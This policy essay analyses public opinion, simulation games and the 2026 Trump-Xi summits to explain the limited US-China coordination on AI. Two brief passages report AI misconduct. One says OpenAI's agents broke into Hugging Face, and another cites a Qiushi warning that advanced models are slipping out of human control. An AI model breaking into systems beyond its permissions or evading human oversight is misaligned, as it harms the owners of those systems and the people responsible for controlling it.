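Before showing people the plans, Lundgren and Tallberg asked them whether they saw AI as more of an opportunity or a risk. Those who saw a risk favoured safety more strongly, but differed little from others in whether they preferred national or international rules. People were more likely to want international rules if they thought their country should work with others at some cost to its sovereignty. International rules were also more popular for AI in warfare than for AI in the workplace or policing, probably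 because the harm more obviously crosses borders.

The study varied the plans, not people's beliefs, so it shows that fear and support for international rules are weakly related, but not how support would change if people became more afraid. About 39% of the sample failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them did not change the main results.

People who fear AI may be more supportive of its military use. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive, although the researchers had predicted the opposite before collecting the data. People who saw AI as beneficial were also more supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. If AI is dangerous, these respondents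 may not want their own country to be without it.

This is another correlation, and someone can want their army to have AI and still want a treaty limiting it. But it fits Amodei's case, in which fear of reckless Chinese projects was a reason not to fall behind.

### Whether Americans think they are winning

Few Americans believe that their country is ahead in AI. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the United States or China was more advanced. While 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said neither, and 33% were unsure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the United States, but only 17% of them did, while 30% said China. Zhang and Dafoe found a weaker version of this pattern in 2018, when 53% of Americans rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world and 46%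 said the same of American research.

The public is probably wrong about this, since American models score higher on most tests. But their belief makes overconfidence an unlikely reason for American voters to oppose an agreement. If they opposed one to protect America's position, they would more likely do so for fear of falling further behind. Their leaders may be more confident.

Surveys seem to disagree about how much Americans want their country to lead in AI. Pew found that 43% thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports 72%, from a survey of 2,000 adults that spring. It concludes that the answer to whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win is "a resounding yes".

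Most of this disagreement comes from which answers the researchers counted. RAND used a scale from 0 to 10 and counted every score of 6 or more, although 6 is just one step above the middle. Only 44% gave a 9 or a 10, almost the same as Pew's figure for "extremely" or "very" important. If Pew had also counted the 34% who said "somewhat important", its total would have been 77%, slightly higher than RAND's. In both surveys, about two-fifths of people care a great deal about leading and about another third care to some degree.

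Americans can want to lead in AI and still support shared oversight. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) used the same RAND survey to study whom Americans would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who named an option, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a public-private one. That combined share may overstate support for international oversight, because a public-private partnership can be entirely American.

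People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose every option, including a multinational partnership, over "none of the above". People who worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but no more likely to choose a multinational partnership. So a preference for a national solution was associated more with worry about China than with a desire for American leadership.

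Worry about a Chinese lead in AI seems to be mainly about China rather than AI. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. This supports the view that distrust of a rival is a separate obstacle to coordination, which better information about AI may not remove.

### How the question changes the answer

In an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if these might give China the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. In another Change Research survey a year earlier, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's development of AI.

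Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and a lead in AI but put safety first when they cannot have both. This is a reasonable reading, but the survey question was about domestic rules. Someone who would accept a smaller lead to make American AI safer might still reject a treaty that worked only if China complied.

The alternative that a survey offers can make an even larger difference. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted that June. In it, 63% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's when the only alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Supporters and opponents of a moratorium could therefore both cite this survey as evidence that Americans agree with them. Leaders' support for limits may likewise depend on what they expect to happen without those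 limits.

The word "international" can also refer to different groups of countries. In the same survey, 55% supported international coordination and 26% opposed it, but the question was about coordinating with allies on standards. Most Republicans and most Democrats also wanted export controls to keep AI from adversaries. These answers are consistent, but they are weak evidence of whether people would support an agreement with China.

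An earlier survey by the institute was similarly ambiguous. In 2024, TIME reported that 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements. Only 23% wanted to build such systems as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. Half of voters therefore preferred restraint to racing, but the option they chose had the United States imposing restraint from a position of strength rather than negotiating it.

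Many of these polls come from organisations with a stake in the answers. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for more cautious development, and a coalition of artists' organisations commissioned the poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). Sponsors can influence the results without falsifying anything, by choosing which trade-offs to ask about. A defence company that asked whether voters would accept a Chinese lead in military AI would probably get a different headline finding.

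### What Chinese students said

Independent surveys in China are rarer. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, whose graduates often reach influential positions. About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26% agreed.

About 80% of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% worried that it could eventually threaten the human race. More of them opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems (43%) than supported one (35%). In American polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% supported a similar pause.

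The students' answers match what one would expect from people who think AI is important but not very dangerous.

The answers on cooperation deserve some caution. Students can think that safety requires cooperation without trusting the United States or accepting its terms. The Chinese government also publicly supports cooperation, and students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the authorities may have influenced answers to the more political questions. They also note that students at two elite universities don't represent the country. Chinese respondents in the seven-country study preferred national rules, although that question was about who should regulate AI, not whether safety requires American help.

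### What happens in simulation games

Players in a simulation game have to act on their opinions and deal with the response, which survey respondents do not. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and all try to develop AI that would radically transform society.

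In the simulation games, the companies usually race each other. They tell governments that they take safety seriously but often neglect it internally. They then side with their own governments, forming an American and a Chinese bloc. Stealing model weights or algorithms is one of the most common moves. Several teams often reach the most advanced AI at about the same time, so there is no single winner. When one bloc pulls ahead, the other often uses military force to stop it from deploying its system.

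In simulation games, players usually make agreements only when governments impose them. Even then, trust is hard to establish and deception is common. Yet games that end well almost always involve cooperation between competitors.

These patterns fit both main explanations for the lack of coordination. Players race because they expect a prize, and their agreements are fragile because they cannot tell who is cheating. The losing bloc's use of force also supports the argument that the winner of a race would still have to deal with its rival.

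The organisers came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement guaranteeing that both democratic and non-democratic governments will keep their autonomy, whoever develops the most advanced AI first. Such a guarantee would reduce the winner's advantage only if the loser believed it, so it raises another commitment problem.

The games are weak evidence of how governments would behave. The findings rely on what three facilitators remembered, and people tend to remember the games that were most dramatic or that fitted their expectations. An independent interviewer used a structured method to collect their recollections, which helps, but no interview could recover what the facilitators had forgotten or never noticed.

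Some of the results also follow from the game's design. Intelligence Rising is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and players start in conditions that resemble a race. They can't decide that AI will change little, because the game assumes that it will change a great deal. Players' own politics also affect how they play. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, so an American would probably play Xi Jinping even less convincingly.

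Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running a game as an experiment. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues did this for nuclear crises in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), with 580 players. They varied whether the players' side had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable. Researchers could similarly vary players' chances of winning the race in an AI game and count how many groups signed an agreement.

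### From the public to heads of government

None of these samples includes the people who would sign an AI agreement, though this may matter less than it seems. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments on political elites with matching experiments on the public and found that the two groups responded more similarly than scholars usually assume. If he is right, a message that barely changes voters' views of cooperation may not change officials' views much either.

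Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs with everyone else. The first group cared somewhat less about putting safety ahead of innovation, but did not differ significantly on national and international rules. Most people in that group, though, have never negotiated with a foreign government. Unlike them, a president has secret intelligence and advisers who disagree, and makes decisions knowing that the other side will respond.

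Public opinion can still affect leaders by making an agreement politically easier or harder at home, as it did with missile defence in the 1960s. On AI, American voters seem more willing to accept rules than their government has been to make them, so voters are probably not the main reason Washington avoids modest agreements. They may be a bigger obstacle to a limit on AI development, since an opponent could present it as a gift to a country that many voters think is already ahead.

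A direct test of the two beliefs would need people who have negotiated agreements or advised governments on AI, ideally from both the United States and China. Each participant would read a briefing in which four estimates varied at random:

- how much AI will change the economy and military power;
- their own side's chance of getting to advanced AI first, for example 50% or 80%;
- the chance that developers lose control of it;
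- the chance that inspectors would catch a country that cheated.

Participants would then accept or reject the same three proposals: an incident hotline, common testing rules and a limit on development. The researchers would also ask participants what they now believed, to check that the briefing had changed their minds. If confidence is the main obstacle, people with an 80% chance of winning should reject the limit far more often than people with a 50% chance, even when inspectors catch nearly every violation. If verification is the main obstacle, participants' decisions should depend much more on the quality of inspection than on their odds of winning.

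The study would need about 800 answers to reliably detect a ten-point difference in the share of people who accept a proposal. The models also predict that expecting AI to be important has opposite effects depending on how dangerous it seems. Detecting a ten-point interaction between these two beliefs would take about 3,100 answers. No researcher is likely to recruit that many officials, but several hundred could each judge a series of briefings, much as people in the seven-country study judged nine pairs of plans. Chinese officials would be the hardest to recruit, and their answers would be the hardest to trust, since even anonymous students may have hesitated to contradict their government.

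## How the beliefs of American and Chinese leaders compare with their diplomacy

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Around these meetings, Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, often said who they thought was winning on AI and how dangerous they thought AI was. This gives a rare chance to compare what leaders say they believe about AI with what they agree to, sometimes only hours apart. The comparison is not an experiment, because nobody varied the leaders' beliefs.

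### What each explanation predicts

| If the leaders... | They would agree on | Talks would stop |
|---|---|---|
| expect little from AI | Anything cheap, without much interest | When other subjects crowd AI out |
| expect to win | Anything that leaves the lead alone | At limits on development, because these give up the lead |
| distrust each other | Anything that needs little checking | At limits on development, over cheating and inspection |
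| are bargaining over trade | Whatever brings tariff cuts or chips in return | When the other side stops paying |

Leaders who expect to win the AI race and leaders who fear being cheated would sign almost the same agreements, since both would accept a hotline and reject a moratorium. We therefore can't tell from the agreements alone which motive limits coordination. The reasons leaders gave and the point at which talks stopped are better evidence.

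### Beijing, May

The two governments had held only one formal dialogue on AI before, in May 2024 under President Biden. It produced no joint statement or specific project, according to Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risks then lapsed.

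On 19 May 2026, four days after Trump left Beijing, China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The White House had not formally announced it, but Trump and Bessent had both talked about it on television.

Trump told Fox News that AI was "mostly a great thing" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". He said that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that he wanted some, but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Bessent told CNBC that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced AI industry, so the "two A.I. superpowers" were going to start talking. He wanted the two countries to agree on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state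 actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

Both men therefore thought America was well ahead, but only Trump treated the competition as an obstacle. Bessent mentioned the lead while explaining why talks would happen. His wording was loose, but he seems to have thought a country with a comfortable lead could risk talking, which is close to Jervis's view that states find it easier to trust others if they can survive being cheated.

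A month later, Bessent sounded less comfortable. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he stressed the need for the United States to stay ahead. A government can believe it is winning and still fear losing, and either one gives it a reason to refuse a limit on AI development.

### Washington, September

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. When reporters asked Trump about this the next day, he said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026)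 reports that soon afterwards he complained of a "sick conspiracy" against AI.

In these remarks, Trump addresses all four expectations about AI. He thinks that AI matters enormously, the dangers are mostly imaginary, America will probably come first, and the winner gets nearly everything. In the worked example from the section on incentives, a leader who sees no danger refuses an equal deal whenever his side's chance of winning is above 50%. Trump's view was slightly less absolute than that leader's, because he accepted that AI needed some regulation and argued that winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

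Meanwhile, his own Treasury secretary, Bessent, proposed a safety measure at talks with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit. Under the proposal, each country would notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met on 24 September, Xi said in his opening remarks that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Late the next evening, the White House announced that the two countries had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, and would create a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*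 (2026) says that both governments confirmed the channel and the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Less than a day after the announcement, Trump told reporters outside the White House that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to other things he calls hoaxes, including global warming. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes his reason for keeping the two countries' AI efforts apart: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He said that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time" on AI at the summit.

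Trump was objecting to things other than the agreement he had just made. "Integrating" and "opening up" suggest sharing technology or combining programmes, and "brakes" referred to a slowdown, which American lawmakers and executives were asking for. He had no complaint about the incident channel, which would reveal very little to China about how American models work and would not slow their development.

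*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that the United States was committed to dialogue but that dialogue could not "drift toward global governance". In those remarks he objected to "a globalist scheme of control" and did not mention a lead over China. That objection could apply to almost any subject. The same administration had already withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, where no comparable technological lead was at stake.

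### Shenzhen, November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

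On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the APEC meeting that day, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also mentioned harmful elements that needed careful management, which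 is a milder position than calling the warnings a hoax.

The most specific result became public the following day. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Asked how these positions fitted together, he replied in effect that a rule about human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

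Bessent set the military rule apart because it didn't affect the race, not because it was easy to verify. It would be hard to verify, because an inspector would have to know how a command system works and how officers use it in a war. If that difficulty were the main obstacle to agreements at this level, a rule of this kind should have been among the last that the two governments accepted. They may have accepted it because each wants to keep its own generals in charge of its weapons anyway, so neither would gain much by cheating.

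The agreement is also evidence that neither government objects to every commitment on military AI, even though both declined to endorse a non-binding document on the subject at A Coruña nine months earlier. They may have disliked particular passages in that document, or preferred to settle the matter between themselves rather than among 85 states.

### The American and Chinese accounts

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
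|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump and Bessent mention talks on guardrails in interviews | The foreign ministry announces a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | An "AI dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump mentions "minimum guardrails"; Bessent mentions human involvement in major military decisions | Xi calls for joint work to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control; Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence" |

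The American and Chinese accounts from September match most closely. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarises the Chinese release. The two governments' accounts agree on the dialogue, its date and the channel, and differ only on what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese release kept "artificial intelligence", and a ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects" the American change.

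The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen are harder to reconcile. EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese ministry's version, so the evidence for the "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump's description, and the evidence for the military rule comes mainly from Bessent's. An American official may describe a friendly exchange of views as an agreement, especially when the trip has produced little else to announce.

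The governments can also attach different meanings to the same words. After the May meeting, Liu (2026) observed in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that both governments claimed "stability" but meant different things by it, and called this a useful ambiguity. By September the two governments had agreed on a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then explained that fairness meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). On the same day, Trump told reporters that America would keep its lead.

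### Agreements by level of coordination

| Level | What the two governments agreed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | A dialogue, an incident channel and, if Bessent's plans work out, an exchange of testing methods | Which incidents to report and what to do after an alert |
| Common practices | Human involvement in major military decisions, and undefined "minimum guardrails" | Common tests or standards for new models |
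| Limits on development | Nothing | Any slowdown or moratorium |

Even the agreements to share information are limited. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. More than seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had yet said publicly who would staff it. The exchange of testing methods also does not establish a common practice, because the two governments can explain their tests to each other without adopting the same ones.

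Still, coordination grew over the year. In May the leaders agreed to talk, in September they agreed to warn each other, and in November, by Bessent's account, they accepted a principle about weapons. Trump's view of the race did not change. He said in both May and September that America was leading "by a lot". Confidence in a lead was therefore compatible with more cooperation, as long as it required only small concessions.

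Biden's government took the dangers of AI much more seriously in public than Trump's, and in 2023 it required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Yet its diplomacy with China produced one dialogue and one principle, that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Trump, who compares the dangers to a hoax, got about as much and possibly a little more. A president's opinion of the danger seems to have made little difference to the modest agreements that were available.

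One reason may be that AI had changed. By the time Trump went to Beijing, Anthropic had built a model that could find and combine software flaws by itself, and by September OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Officials who expected more such incidents had a reason to want a diplomatic channel, regardless of the president's views on extinction.

Trump, however, rejected a slowdown in AI development three times in September, each time saying that America was ahead and should stay there. Nobody in Washington seems to have said publicly that a joint slowdown would be desirable if inspectors could verify it. Talks stopped before inspection became an issue, as one would expect if beliefs about winning were the main obstacle. The chip rule of 16 November was the only measure in this record that restrained AI development, and it did so only in China.

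### Why the country behind might want restraint

Xi's public statements are much more cautious than Trump's. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and asked for human control of AI in both Washington and Shenzhen. Before the Beijing summit, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter about AI safety in China.

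In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The article warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

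A sceptic could reply that restraint benefits a country that is behind. Rules that slow the leader give other countries time to catch up, and international standards would give Beijing influence over American laboratories. For example, in 1946 the Soviet Union proposed that all countries destroy their atomic bombs, at a time when it had none.

But in the formal models discussed earlier, the country that is behind has the most reason to resist an agreement that freezes the gap. So if China's position comes from being behind, we would expect Beijing to support common rules but oppose any terms that would keep it in second place.

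China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's plan, which combined a slowdown with continued chip controls. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, supports exchanging incident reports and model-testing methods, but says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines. Xi did not propose a moratorium at any of the three meetings. His requests for common practices go one level beyond what Trump will accept from an international body, but stop one level short of a limit on development.

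Chinese leaders may not think they are losing. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the September talks to US fears that China was gaining the upper hand. As evidence, they cited AI partnerships that China had signed with 28 countries in July. If officials in both capitals believe their own side's publicity, this is a mild case of mutual optimism. Americans judge success by the quality of their models, while Chinese commentators judge it by the number of countries that want to work with China.

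The Chinese warnings may still be sincere, since a government can fear a technology and also benefit from saying so. The Qiushi essay is better evidence of real concern than a summit speech, because its main readers are party officials rather than foreign diplomats, and telling them that AI may escape control does nothing to speed up the adoption drive described earlier. But it is a single essay about global governance, published in the month China hosted APEC. It shows that a leading party journal is willing to print such a warning, but it is weaker evidence of what agreements Xi would sign.

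Chinese policy could give clearer evidence of whether Beijing's calls for caution come from fear of AI or from self-interest. If Beijing made its own laboratories delay a powerful model until it passed safety tests, while American companies carried on, it would be accepting a disadvantage for the sake of caution, which it does not do by calling on the leading country to slow down.

### A government outside the race

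Britain has no realistic prospect of building the most advanced AI first. On 30 November, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

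The race explanation would predict this position for a country that cannot win. Britain has no lead to lose, and it would suffer from a catastrophe as much as any other country. Disclosure and independent checks would also give its officials information about foreign laboratories that they have few other ways to get.

Countries outside the race do not always take this attitude, however. In February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, though it was no closer to winning the race than before. Its new prime minister and nearly two years of rapid progress in AI are more plausible reasons for the change than its place in the race.

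The compact is also less demanding than Burnham's warning suggests. Its four subjects involve exchanging information and adopting common practices, not limiting development. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law. His government is therefore asking other countries for commitments that it has not yet made binding on British companies.

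Burnham will also need the agreement of the United States, which holds the G20 presidency before Britain and has asked the group not to govern AI. He may find it easier to get Trump to support the words "human control" than independent checks on American models.

### Trade, elections and distrust

AI was a small part of all three meetings. The September release also covered tariffs, drugs, Iran and the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. Reuters reported that each country's trade negotiators were coordinating the AI talks, and according to a Fudan University analysis that cites the report, the dialogue is likely to lean towards trade matters such as export controls. Bessent, a finance minister, led the American side. The AI agreements may have been bargaining chips, or an easy way to give a summit one more result.

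Trade probably explains who negotiated and when, but it explains the content of the talks less well. Chips are the most obvious thing China wants from the United States in this field, and Washington restricted them further three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing continued the AI talks anyway. Trump left Shenzhen without a final deal on tariffs but still spoke of guardrails. If the two governments were exchanging AI safety for trade concessions, neither seems to have received much.

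Domestic politics gave Trump reasons to sound more cautious as the year went on. AI had become an election issue, partly because of the land, water and electricity that data centres use. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails". Two weeks after the Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections, Trump told NBC that he favoured minimum guardrails.

Trump had already said in May, long before the election, that he wanted "some guardrails", so the timing may not mean that he was responding to voters. He also kept supporting data centres while candidates from both parties avoided them, and he would probably have changed that position first if he were following voters on AI. Domestic politics may instead have pushed him the other way by encouraging him to treat warnings about AI as another attack from his opponents, as his comparison with global warming suggests.

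The two governments distrust each other. In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for Good* (2026) accused some American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation. Bessent's warning about illusions and his talk of dangerous Chinese models show that he distrusts China.

This explanation fits Trump poorly. He calls Xi his friend, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes him telling Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem. That may be flattery. But Trump complained about losing a lead, whereas a leader who wanted a limit on AI and doubted China's word would normally complain about cheating, as American presidents have often done over nuclear weapons.

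Distrust could still have blocked coordination at an earlier, less visible stage. If American officials assume that China would cheat, they may never draft a proposal for the president to reject, and the record would contain no dispute over inspections. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their commitment to competing makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Her description fits both leaders who want to win and leaders who assume that the other side wants to win.

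### Public words and private views

Trump's statements may not reflect what he thinks. Saying "We're leading by a lot" pleases voters and investors and is useful in negotiations. It also overstates the evidence, since estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from several months to nine months. A president who privately worried that the lead was slipping would have the same reasons to boast in public, but he would refuse a slowdown out of fear rather than confidence.

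The government's actions suggest more concern about danger than the president's language does. The United States proposed the incident channel, which it probably wouldn't have done if everyone in the administration thought that AI incidents were "things that won't happen". The simplest explanation is that Trump and his officials disagree, or that they are thinking of different dangers. Trump was dismissing the idea that AI will kill everyone, while Bessent was worried about hackers, terrorists and misread accidents. A person can believe both that AI won't kill everyone and that two nuclear powers should be able to phone each other if a model attacks a power grid.

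Private records might settle some of this, but they will stay closed for years. The archives from 1946, for example, show that Truman's confidence came largely from one general's estimate. Historians may eventually learn who told Trump that America was leading by a lot, what measure they used, and whether anyone told him that the gap might close.

### An offer that nobody made

No government publicly offered Trump a joint slowdown with inspections, which leaves a larger gap in the record than the missing archives do. He turned down a slowdown by American companies, combined AI programmes and global regulation. The slowdown would have reduced America's lead, and combined programmes might have given China American technology. A joint limit that kept the two countries' relative positions would have done neither, so his stated reason for refusing would not apply to it.

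Trump might refuse even an agreement that preserved the American lead, because negotiating one is worth the trouble only to a leader who thinks that racing could end in catastrophe. On this reasoning, he would reject agreements that let China catch up because he is confident of winning, and any others because he doesn't believe racing is dangerous.

This makes it risky to treat Trump's stated reason as the whole explanation. He talks about the lead because the slowdowns people propose to him would mostly take away America's lead. If Xi offered a limit that preserved the lead, Trump's answer would show whether he had been protecting it or saw no problem to solve. If he accepted the limit in principle and the talks then failed over inspectors, the explanation based on distrust and verification would look much stronger.

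Such an offer would also test Xi, because the Chinese government has asked for rules but hasn't said whether it would accept one that kept China in second place. The two presidents are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
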